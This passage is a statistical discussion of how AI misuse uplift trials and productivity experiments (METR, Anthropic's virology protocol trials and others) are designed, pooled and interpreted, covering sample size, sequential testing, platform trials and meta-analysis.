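Extra tasks reduce only one of the two kinds of noise in a trial like METR's. If half the tasks are done with AI, the variance of the estimated effect is:

variance = (variance between people / number of people) + (4 × variance within people / total tasks)

The variance between people measures how much AI's effect differs from person to person. The variance within people measures how much one person's tasks differ. The 4 appears because each condition gets only half the tasks. Giving each person more tasks shrinks the second term toward zero but doesn't change the first.

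The next table starts from the numbers of people and tasks in METR's trial, but the variances are invented. On a logarithmic scale of time, AI's effect has an SD of 0.3 between people, and one person's task times have an SD of 0.6 after adjustment.

| People | Total tasks | Smallest slowdown detectable |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 246 | 35% |
| 16 | 984 | 27% |
| 16 | Unlimited | 23% |
| 64 | 246 | 27% |
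| 64 | 984 | 16% |

(These are illustrative calculations for two-sided tests at 5 percent with 80 percent power, using the normal curve.)

With 16 people, no number of tasks gets the minimum detectable effect below 23 percent. Recruiting 64 people and giving them about four tasks each works as well as giving 16 people about 60 tasks each.

Researchers can leave out the first term if they care only about the people in the study. Becker and colleagues leave it out of their default interval, partly because they didn't choose their developers at random. When they also resampled the developers, to reflect who might have taken part, the interval was somewhat wider. Researchers who study misuse want to learn about attackers who weren't in the study, so they can never leave the first term out.

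The trial also shows that many tasks from a few people provide little evidence about how AI's effect differs between kinds of people. Only one developer reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, the main AI tool in the study, and this developer worked about 25 percent faster with AI, a hint that skilled users benefit. After publication, a second developer admitted misreporting his experience, which was over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks reduced the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero.

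Randomizing tasks doesn't remove order effects either. The developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, so they could have saved their best hours for the tasks they had to do without it. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this but couldn't rule it out. Compliance was fairly good in the recordings they checked. Developers used AI on three of the 54 tasks that prohibited it, and didn't use it on about 16 percent of the tasks that allowed it.

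In misuse studies, the design works better for short, separate questions, like those Zhang and colleagues gave their ten novices, than for long projects. If a novice spends eight weeks trying to produce a virus, researchers have only one project to randomize for that person.

### Selection in METR's later experiments

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It should have been much more precise than the first, but by February 2026 Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were unreliable.

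The raw estimates suggested that AI sped up work, changing task times by −18 percent for the returning developers (95 percent interval −38 to +9) and by −4 percent for the new ones (−15 to +9). However, METR (2026) explains that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

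The missing tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has 30 tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for ten of them but does nothing for the other 20. AI then saves 10 hours out of 60, or 17 percent. If the developer submits only the 20 tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the study will find no effect. Adding a thousand more tasks chosen the same way would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

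Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Time was also harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Misuse trials could have the same problem. If the people who rely most on AI refuse to risk being assigned to the control arm, the trial will probably understate uplift.

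All the solutions METR considered have drawbacks. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments might persuade more people to accept the rules. Randomizing developers instead of tasks would give them less reason to hold back particular tasks, but might discourage even more people from taking part, since some would have to do all their work without AI. METR also notes that this design has less statistical power.

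Another option was to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a script for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Everyone had AI, and no one could hold back a task. But the pilot measured the difference between two models rather than uplift over the internet alone, and because everyone did the same single task, its precision again depended on the number of participants.

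## Whether trials can keep pace with new models

A trial can give a precise result about a model that people have stopped using. Hong and colleagues ran the Active Site trial from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The AI arm got access to GPT-5 on August 7 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, so it had GPT-5 for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 for only the last 5. The results appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. Between May 28 and July 24, 2026, a period as long as the trial, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

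The new models reached everyone in the AI arm on the same day, so the comparison between the arms stayed fair. But the trial measured the effect of a changing set of chatbots, not of any one model. Paskov and colleagues worry more about changes that researchers don't notice, or that reach only some participants. One of their interviewees saw a supposedly unchanged model start to refuse more requests. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version for the length of a study.

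A fixed model version still becomes outdated, and how much that matters depends on the trial's result. If newer models are at least as helpful as older ones, evidence of dangerous uplift remains a reason for caution about later models. Evidence of little uplift goes out of date much faster. Hong and colleagues point out that newer models built for biology make fewer errors in analyzing sequences and writing protocols, so the trial's null result may be weak evidence of what novices could do today.

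In his post for METR, Righetti accepts that trials can't fit into release schedules and proposes running them separately, about every six months at first and more often later. Each trial could test several models, since he thinks adding a model is straightforward once the participants are there. Companies would keep using benchmarks for the releases in between, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks. The plan assumes that companies can tighten safeguards after a release. In case constant evidence is needed, Righetti suggests a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting as new models come out. A laboratory the size of Active Site's could run about six eight-week groups of 153 people a year if it were always full.

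### Looking at the results early

Researchers could also get answers sooner by analyzing the results while people are still joining the trial, but each additional test increases the chance of a false positive. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, and researchers run a two-sided test at the 5 percent level at equally spaced points, stopping as soon as a result is significant. The false positive rate is 8.3 percent with two tests, 12.6 percent with four, and 19.3 percent with ten.

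Sequential testing keeps the overall rate at 5 percent by making each look stricter. A common version, called error spending, treats the 5 percent as a budget:

1. Before the trial, decide how much of the budget to use by each point, such as when half the participants have finished.
2. At the first look, set the P value threshold equal to the amount available so far.
3. At each later look, set the threshold so that the chance of a first false positive at that look equals the newly available amount.

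The two best-known patterns are named after O'Brien and Fleming, and Pocock. The table shows them for four equally spaced looks.

| Participants finished | O'Brien-Fleming threshold | Budget used | Pocock threshold | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | P < 0.00005 | 0.005% | P < 0.018 | 1.8% |
| 50% | P < 0.004 | 0.4% | P < 0.018 | 3.2% |
| 75% | P < 0.019 | 2.1% | P < 0.018 | 4.2% |
| 100% | P < 0.043 | 5% | P < 0.018 | 5% |

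O'Brien-Fleming saves nearly all of the budget for the end, while Pocock uses the same threshold throughout. Suppose a trial with a single analysis would need 100 people per arm to detect an effect of 0.4 SD with 80 percent power. With four looks, the trial needs up to about 102 per arm under O'Brien-Fleming and 120 under Pocock. If the effect really is 0.4 SD, early stopping reduces the average to about 83 and 80. If there is no effect, the averages are about 102 and 117. (These illustrative calculations, and those below for futility and shared controls, are for two-sided tests at 5 percent, using the normal curve.)

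Pocock is better at detecting a large danger quickly. If the chatbot adds 0.8 SD, the trial stops at the first look about 77 percent of the time under Pocock and 12 percent under O'Brien-Fleming. But O'Brien-Fleming would stop that trial by the halfway point nearly 90 percent of the time, and it requires almost no extra participants, so it seems the better choice for most small trials.

Stopping early also exaggerates the effect. At Pocock's first look, with 30 people per arm, a trial can stop only if the observed gap is at least 0.6 SD. If the true effect is 0.4 SD, the published estimate from a trial that stops there will be at least 50% too high.

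### Stopping for futility and changing the sample size

Researchers can also stop a trial because it is unlikely to produce a significant result, which statisticians call stopping for futility. The usual measure is conditional power, the chance of a significant final result given the data so far and an assumed true effect. In the trial with 100 people per arm and a single final test, conditional power for an effect of 0.4 SD falls from 80 percent to about 21 percent if the arms are tied halfway through. A rule that stops the trial at the halfway point if conditional power is below 20 percent would end about half of trials of chatbots that provide no uplift. It would reduce overall power by less than half a percentage point.

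Stopping a trial early for futility saves money, which suits a drug company that wants to abandon a failing drug. It is less attractive when the purpose is to show that a model is safe, because the company loses much of the evidence it would need for a non-inferiority test. If the arms show no difference with 50 people in each, the 95 percent interval extends about 0.39 SD on either side of zero. Finishing the trial would narrow that to 0.28 SD.

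Blinded re-estimation helps correct bad guesses made at the planning stage. Partway through the trial, an analyst looks at the combined results of both arms, without knowing who was in which, and recalculates the sample size. Because the analyst never sees the difference between the arms, the recalculation barely affects the false positive rate.

Checking the overall success rate after the first 76 people could have helped the Active Site trial. At the planned success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent in the two arms, about 22 of them would have succeeded. At the trial's final success rate, four or five would have. Detecting the planned odds ratio of 2.9 with 90 percent power would then have required about 310 people per arm instead of 75 (one-sided test at 5 percent, normal approximation). The organizers could have recruited more people, made the tasks easier or decided that the trial wasn't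 worth continuing.

Hong and colleagues randomized all 153 people in a single batch, so by the time anyone could have learned that success was rare, it was too late to enroll more people or fewer. Stopping early would have saved some weeks in the laboratory, but people need time to complete the whole sequence, so an interim analysis would have had even fewer successes to count. A blinded interim analysis could at most have prompted the organizers to give everyone more time, and they do suggest longer trials in future.

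Starting people in stages would make sequential methods useful but lengthen the trial. Four eight-week groups, run one after another, would take 32 weeks, and the last group would have different models from the first. Sequential methods suit short written tasks much better, because one person can finish before the next begins and the trial may still take only a few weeks.

### Sharing a control arm between models

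A platform trial can add and drop treatment arms while it runs, and all of them share a control arm. In uplift research, each new model would be an arm, and one group with only the internet would be the control for all of them.

A platform trial, which compares several models with one shared control group, needs fewer participants than separate trials. Three separate trials with 50 people per arm need 300 participants. A platform trial with 40 people for each of the three models and 68 controls needs 188, and it estimates each model's effect with about the same precision. The drawback is that if the 68 controls happen to perform poorly, all three models will look more dangerous than they are.

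The saving is harder to get when models arrive one after another. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) distinguishes concurrent controls, who join while a given arm is open, from non-concurrent controls, who joined before it opened. Using both gives more power, but only the comparison with concurrent controls is randomized. When non-concurrent controls are included, anything that changed after they joined can look like an effect of the new model.

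Several things change over time in uplift research. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that even the same people would perform differently six months later because they would know chatbots better. Non-AI tools can also improve, and organizers may change the time allowed. Suppose participants in the second half of a platform trial would score 0.3 SD higher than those in the first half, whatever tools they had. Comparing 50 people using a useless new model with 50 controls from the first half would then give a significant result about 32 percent of the time. With 500 people in each group, it would do so almost every time.

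Statisticians can try to estimate the change and subtract it. In the simplest version, the analysis includes a separate step up or down for each new period, estimated from the arms that were open both before and after the step. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (2021) finds that this adds power and controls false positives if the change adds the same amount to scores in every arm. Otherwise, there may be too many false positives. *Statistical modeling to adjust for time trends in adaptive platform trials* (2024) reports that a model can allow trends to differ between arms, but the old controls then add no power.

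Uplift trials probably break the equal-trend assumption. As people get better at using chatbots, scores should rise in the AI arms but hardly at all in the control arm. The adjustment would attribute some of that improvement to the controls and understate the new model's uplift. The 2021 paper still concludes that the gain in efficiency can outweigh the risk of bias, especially with small samples. A sensible compromise is to report the concurrent comparison as the main result and the larger one beside it.

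### Anthropic's virology protocol trial

Anthropic ran something close to a small platform trial for Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in April 2026. PhD-level biologists with no background in biological weapons or defense had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric with 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

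The comparison had four arms. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. The fourth arm was five runs of Mythos Preview working alone. Anthropic also showed an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5, in which ten people used the model and eleven were controls. The last column of the table gives each model's score on a benchmark of practical virology questions. The scores for the two newer models come from *Section 2*, an online summary of the April system card.

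| Model | People | Days to use the 16 hours | Mean critical failures | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 | 0.477 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 | 0.483 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 | 0.574 |

Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. It also reports that they did better on average than people with Opus 4.6, but does not call that difference significant. With arms of 12 and 10, a gap of 2.3 failures would be significant only if the standard deviation were below about 2.6 failures (two-sided t test at 5 percent).

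Oddly, people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic warns that the extra day may explain some differences. The participants were also different people, and with ten in each group, a gap of one failure could easily be chance. The trial can't separate these explanations, so it can't show whether the newer model was less helpful. Even the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview groups may not have run at the same time, because Anthropic's February system card for Opus 4.6 already lists a virology protocol evaluation.

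The earlier trials show how much the choice of controls can matter. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that people given four days with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, 1.97 times as much as controls given the same time. In the previous trial, of Opus 4, both groups had two days, and the controls scored about 0.27, compared with 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial (calculated from the published ratios). Anthropic rightly compared each model with its own controls. Reusing the old controls would have raised Opus 4.5's uplift to about 2.4-fold, above the twofold level that Anthropic had preregistered as an important signal.

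The threshold changed between trials as well. The other preregistered signal for Opus 4.5 was an average below 4.5 critical failures. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic called a result notable only if the average was below 1.8, reasoning that the task involved a known, published protocol. The average was 4.3, well above the new threshold but low enough to meet the old one. Anthropic had said in November that its thresholds were very conservative and might change, since a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. That argument is reasonable, but changing the threshold makes it harder to track progress from one model to the next.

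Even this quick trial used an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview, because human trials take longer than automated tests. Anthropic began using an early version of the model internally on February 24 and published the system card six weeks later. It used automated scores to check that the final version was similar to the snapshot tested.

The series then seems to have stopped, since the system cards for Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September don't list the virology protocol trial among their evaluations. In June, Anthropic instead ran the small chemistry trial and a planning exercise in which all five teams had the model. In September, it wrote that it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the trials are unlikely to change its assessment.

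Anthropic repeated its exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, and the result reversed. In June, generalist teams took the top two places. In September, with a slightly more capable model, the two specialist teams narrowly outscored the three generalist teams overall. But the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With only five or six teams in each round, neither result is strong evidence about whether the new model helped more. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers urged Anthropic to scale up its human evaluations.

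### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating a new model's uplift without running a trial. They would use past trials to fit a regression of this form:

predicted uplift = weight 1 × score on benchmark 1 + weight 2 × score on benchmark 2 + …

A developer could then use the new model's benchmark scores to predict its uplift, and save human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is above a set limit. Different dangers could have different benchmarks, such as biology exams for one and coding tests for another.

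There isn't nearly enough data yet to tell whether benchmark scores predict uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine uplift ratios from past studies, covering five reports and four kinds of task. With only nine data points, three benchmarks unrelated to uplift would still appear to explain about 38 percent of the variation on average. Some of the variation also has nothing to do with the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears three times, with ratios of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32, and its benchmark scores can't explain the differences because they were the same each time.

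The number of trials needed depends on how well benchmarks predict uplift and how noisy the trials are. If a single benchmark had a correlation of 0.7 with measured uplift, detecting the relationship would require testing about 14 models (two-sided test at 5 percent, 80 percent power). If half the variation in measured uplift came from noise, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as about 0.5, and detecting it would require about 30 models. Every model would have to be tested with the same task, rubric and kind of participant. At two trials a year with one model each, testing 30 models would take 15 years. Testing three models in each trial would reduce that to five years, but few of today's benchmarks would still be useful by then.

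Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.5 on the benchmark, but its users made more critical errors in the virology trials. With only three models, any downward trend in errors depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. The benchmark also no longer detects much progress. Anthropic reports a score of 0.56 for Mythos 5 and 0.57 for Mythos Preview, although an outside panel judged Mythos 5 more capable. A regression on this benchmark would have predicted no increase in uplift from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

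Testing a new model alone on the trial's task may be a better guide. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an arm in which the AI works without a person, and developers can rerun that arm for every release. In Anthropic's trial, the five runs of Mythos Preview alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the 4.3 for people using it. Five runs of one model can't establish a general rule, and a chatbot can't do physical lab work. For written tasks, though, developers could use solo runs to decide which new models most need a human trial.

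## Whether small studies can be pooled

If no single trial has enough participants, researchers can combine several in a meta-analysis. Four trials with ten people per arm together have as many participants as one trial with 40 per arm, but whether they give as much information depends on how similar the trials are.

Supporters of pooling think trials can be combined even when they differ. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, argue that the decision to combine studies should depend on the question. A review could combine telehealth studies of diabetes and lung disease to estimate the average benefit, then check whether it differs between the two diseases. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* adds that the differences between studies remain even if reviewers refuse to pool them, and that summarizing very different studies in words may be more subjective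 than pooling them. Skeptics reply that an average over unlike trials may not describe any model, task or group of people that matters.

### How pooling works

Most meta-analyses use inverse-variance weighting, which gives precise trials more weight:

weight of a trial = 1 / (its standard error)²

pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights

standard error of pooled effect = 1 / √(sum of weights)

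A fixed-effect analysis assumes that all the trials measure the same true effect and that their results differ only by chance. Suppose each of four trials has ten people per arm and the true effect is 0.6 SD. Each trial has a standard error of 0.45 SD and only about 27 percent power. Together they have a standard error of 0.22 SD and about 76 percent power. (The power figures in this section are illustrations for two-sided tests at 5 percent, using the normal curve except where a method calls for the t distribution.)

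The assumption of a single true effect makes sense if several laboratories follow one protocol, but not if they test different chatbots on different tasks. A random-effects analysis assumes that the true effects vary around an average, and it adds their variance, called the between-study variance, to each trial's own variance. If the true effects in the example have an SD of 0.3, each trial's variance rises from 0.20 to 0.29, and the combined power of the four trials falls to about 61 percent. Even that figure assumes that the researchers know the SD is 0.3.

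When effects vary between trials, many small trials can give a more precise pooled estimate than a few large ones. Sixteen trials with ten people per arm and four trials with 40 per arm both have 320 participants. With the same variation in effects, the pooled standard error is 0.13 SD for the 16 small trials and 0.19 SD for the four large ones, because only adding trials averages out the differences between them.

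An average can also hide a dangerous case. A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect of a new, similar trial would probably fall. If true effects average 0.6 SD and vary between trials with a known SD of 0.3, 95 percent of them lie between about 0 and 1.2 SD. In Brini and Leung's example of a drug, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average odds ratio is 1.2 to 1.8, but the prediction interval is 0.7 to 3.1. A doctor would worry about the low end, where the drug does harm, but misuse researchers would worry about the high end, where uplift is greatest.

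### Why a few trials are not enough

Suppose the four trials observe effects of 0, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.2 SD. For trials of equal size, the standard method, named after DerSimonian and Laird, estimates the between-study variance in three steps:

1. Calculate the variance of the observed effects, which is 0.30.
2. Subtract the variance that chance within each trial would produce, which is 0.20.
3. Use the remainder, 0.10, as the between-study variance, or zero if the remainder is negative.

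The average effect is 0.6 SD under every method, but the intervals are very different.

| Method | 95 percent interval, in SD units |
|---|---|
| Fixed effect | 0.16 to 1.04 |
| Standard random effects | 0.06 to 1.14 |
| Hartung-Knapp | −0.27 to 1.47 |
| Prediction interval for a new trial | −1.2 to 2.4 |

The standard interval is too narrow because the method treats 0.10 as the exact between-study variance, although the estimate comes from only four numbers. If the true effects have an SD of 0.3, the method will estimate that variance as zero about 44 percent of the time and give the same result as a fixed-effect analysis.

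In *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis*, IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014) simulated meta-analyses of treatments with no average effect. With four equally large trials and some real variation between them, the standard method gave a false positive 6 to 14 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. With two trials of very unequal size, the rate reached 31 percent.

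The Hartung-Knapp method fixes most of this. It calculates the standard error from how far apart the trials' results are, and uses the t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of trials. With four trials, the interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. In simulations by IntHout and colleagues, the method kept the false positive rate close to 5 percent for four equal trials, though the rate could double when one trial was much larger than the rest. When they reanalyzed 689 medical meta-analyses with the method, a quarter of the results that were significant under the standard method were no longer significant.

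The wider interval reduces power, from 61 to about 34 percent in the four-trial example with an SD of 0.3 between trials. If effects varied that much, a single trial would have about 31 percent power on average, so pooling the four would barely help. Reaching 80 percent power would take about nine such trials.

Low power is common in real meta-analyses too. Jackson and Turner (2017), in *Power analysis for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, examined 1,991 medical meta-analyses using the standard method. Meta-analyses of two studies had more power than their average study only half the time. Those of four studies did so 72 percent of the time, but had more power than their most powerful study only 44.5 percent of the time. They conclude that a random-effects meta-analysis needs at least five studies to improve power reasonably consistently.

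Hartung-Knapp can also produce intervals that are far too narrow. If the four trials estimated effects of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 SD, its interval would run from 0.47 to 0.73, even though each trial has a standard error of 0.45. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, examine a modified version meant to prevent such results. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, think Hartung-Knapp may be a suitable replacement for the standard method but recommend also reporting results from more conventional methods as a check.

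A Bayesian analyst can use a weak prior for how much the true effects vary. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) explains how to choose one when pooling two to five studies. For ratios on a log scale, one option is the positive half of a normal curve with an SD of 0.5. It implies that 95 percent of true ratios lie between about a third of the average ratio and three times the average. This makes extreme variation unlikely without assuming that there is none. With so few studies, the data may hardly change the prior, so researchers should choose it before seeing the results.

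### How similar the existing trials are

A narrative review from mid-2026 shows which trials are available for a meta-analysis. Its author searched papers and companies' system cards for comparisons of people with and without AI on biology tasks, and counted 11 trials. The 11 entries in its table come from only nine studies, because RAND's and OpenAI's each appear twice, under different levels of experience. OpenAI's two cohorts had separate control arms, so they can count as two trials, but RAND had only one set of control teams. The review does not include the experiment that Gupta and colleagues published in July, which had 527 participants across four kinds of weapon.

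Nobody seems to have published a meta-analysis of misuse trials yet. The next table shows why it would be difficult.

| Study | AI | Participants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Public chatbots with safeguards | Teams of three | Experts' scores for attack plans |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4, unrestricted for experts only | PhD biologists and students | Scores for written answers |
| Anthropic, early 2025 | Claude without safeguards | Employees and outsiders | Score on a planning rubric |
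| Romero-Severson and colleagues | ChatGPT o1 | Staff new to biological lab work | Finished laboratory work |
| Hong and colleagues | Several models, updated during the trial | Novices | Success at three laboratory tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several models | Novices | Mostly right or wrong answers |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | PhD biologists | Score on a protocol rubric |
| Gupta and colleagues | Unreleased Amazon model | People with a little college science | Experts' ratings of attack plans |

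A pooled average would combine models from 2023 with models from 2026. It would also combine chatbots that often refused dangerous requests with versions that didn't, so it would estimate neither what the models can do nor how well the safeguards work.

The control arms look more alike, since nearly all had internet access, but one trial used filters to block chatbots, while others offered "basic" resources or a traditional search engine. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described even wider variation across uplift studies, including control arms with access to human experts. As ordinary software gains AI features, an internet-only arm in 2026 may also get more help than one in 2023 did.

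### Why the ratios are not comparable

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the uplift ratio partly solves this problem because it allows "meaningful comparisons" between studies with different performance measures. But a ratio of rubric scores and a ratio of success rates are different quantities, even when the same people do the same task.

Suppose scores follow a normal curve with an SD of 15 percentage points, and a chatbot raises the average from 25 to 50 percent. The table shows the ratio for the average score and for three possible pass marks.

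| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| Share scoring at least 20% | 63% | 98% | 1.5 |
| Share scoring at least 40% | 16% | 75% | 4.7 |
| Share scoring at least 60% | 1% | 25% | 26 |

An analyst who pooled these four ratios as if they came from four trials would find large between-study variation, all of it due to the choice of outcome. Adding the odds ratio of 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues report would mix in another kind of ratio.

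Converting scores to SD units helps with pooling, but the SD depends on who took part. A gain of 10 points is 1 SD in a group whose scores have an SD of 10, but 0.5 SD in a group with an SD of 20. A trial that recruits novices of similar skill can therefore show a larger effect than one with participants of mixed skill, even if the chatbot raises everyone's score by the same number of points.

### Combining the two laboratory trials

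The two published trials that measured success in a laboratory are probably the closest match. The Active Site trial found a risk ratio of 0.79 for its three core tasks, and the Los Alamos pilot found a ratio of 3 for finishing on the first attempt. The table shows the two results combined.

| Method | Pooled risk ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effect | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.2 |
| Standard random effects | 1.2 | 0.4 to 4.3 |
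| Hartung-Knapp | 1.2 | 0.0004 to 3,900 |
| Bayesian, with the weak prior above | 1.2 | 0.4 to 4.4 |

(These are illustrative calculations. They use normal approximations, which are rough with so few successes, and the last interval is a credible interval.)

The Hartung-Knapp interval is useless here because two trials are too few to estimate how much effects vary between studies. The Bayesian interval is more sensible, but mainly because its prior supplies information that the trials don't.

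Even the fixed-effect analysis gives a higher upper limit than the 2.62 from the Active Site trial alone. The ten-person pilot had 6 percent of the participants but gets 29 percent of the weight, because its task was easier and a larger share of people succeeded. A random-effects analysis increases the pilot's weight to 34 percent. Pooling hasn't made the answer clearer here, and it has made the result depend more on which laboratory task people attempted.

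### Counting significant results

When small trials can't be pooled, counting how many found significant uplift is a misleading substitute. In the example where every trial has a true effect of 0.6 SD and 27 percent power, the chance that at least three of the four trials are significant is only about 6 percent. With 20 such trials, the chance that a majority are significant is below 1 percent. A reader who relied on the count would therefore become more confident that there was no effect as trials accumulated, even though a fixed-effect analysis of all 20 would almost certainly detect it.

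The mid-2026 review makes a similar mistake about the two laboratory trials. Neither found a significant difference, and the review concludes that any uplift for novices in the laboratory isn't large enough to be dangerous. However, the pooled intervals all include a threefold increase in success.

The labels are also unreliable. Vaccaro and colleagues list Anthropic's first acquisition-planning trial as significant, but the review calls its results non-significant. Gupta and colleagues write that OpenAI's evaluation had no control groups or randomization, although it had both. Anyone doing a meta-analysis would need to check the original reports.

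### Results that are missing or counted twice

The original reports don't always give enough information to pool their results. Four of the nine evaluations listed by Vaccaro and colleagues have no published effect size, and all four were non-significant. One of them, a virus acquisition trial with 24 participants, comes from a redacted report. A meta-analysis takes a weighted average of effect sizes, so it would probably leave these trials out and overstate uplift.

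Pooling published effects could greatly overstate the true effect. Suppose the true effect is 0.3 SD and every trial has ten people per arm. If researchers publish an effect estimate for every significant result but for only a quarter of the others, the published estimates will average about 0.47 SD.

Other results are never published. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, nine had been published and four were under review, but the researchers didn't expect to publish the other three because of proprietary or security concerns. The usual worry in medicine is that disappointing results stay hidden, but in misuse research a company or government may have more reason to hide an alarming one. Outsiders can't tell which kind of omission is more common, so they don't know whether the published average is too high or too low.

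Some published results share a control group. Anthropic, for example, compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with the same internet-only group. As in a platform trial, chance error in the control arm affects every comparison that uses it. If the arms are the same size, the errors in the two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5. An analyst who pooled the comparisons as if they were independent would get a standard error about 18 percent too small, and a test at the 5 percent level would give a false positive about 11 percent of the time. One solution is to combine the two AI arms before comparing them with the control arm, although this hides any difference between the models.

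Gupta and colleagues also used some control data twice. One group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with the model on the second. Its first-day plans served as controls both for people who had the model from the start and for its own revised plans. If scores on the two days correlate at 0.5, the errors in the two comparisons correlate at about 0.2.

### What common tasks and shared data would add

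Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees want a shared library of tasks and clearer conventions for control arms. If several developers used the same task, rubric and control tools, their results would vary less. In the four-trial example, reducing the SD of true effects from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise power from 61 to about 74 percent, if the researchers knew the SD. But developers who all used the same task would learn less about other tasks, so the library would need several for each kind of danger.

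Gupta and colleagues used similar groups, rating scales and decision rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plans, with 120 to 139 people in each domain. This makes the four results much easier to compare than the trials in the table above, but they also share a design flaw. Nobody in any domain revised a plan on the second day without the model, so all four estimates of help with revision mix the model's effect with the benefit of extra time. Pooling them would not separate the two.

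Even when results come from a common design, there may be too little power to compare them. Gupta and colleagues found that only the radiological plans met their standard for material uplift, and they concluded from this that uplift depends on the domain. But a significant result in one domain and a non-significant result in another don't by themselves show that the effects differ. For plans written from scratch, the true effects in the radiological and biological domains would have to differ by about 0.75 SD for the study to have 80 percent power to detect the difference, even without a correction for multiple tests.

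Companies could make pooling easier without revealing dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon. An analyst needs only the number of people in each arm, the average and SD of their scores (or the number who succeeded), and a note of which trials share a control arm.

If researchers shared each participant's scores confidentially, an analyst could apply the same pass mark to every trial that used the same rubric, adjust for earlier experience in the same way across trials, and make sure nobody was counted twice. They could also check whether skilled users gained more than others within each trial, which would be more reliable than comparing a trial of experts with a trial of novices.

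Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep secure registries of results and combine data from different developers. Paskov and colleagues describe a similar compromise in which trusted reviewers see more detail than the public. An institute could include redacted and unpublished trials in its analysis and publish only the pooled estimate, the prediction interval and the number of trials included. Companies would have to register each trial before it started, because otherwise they could still choose which results to share.
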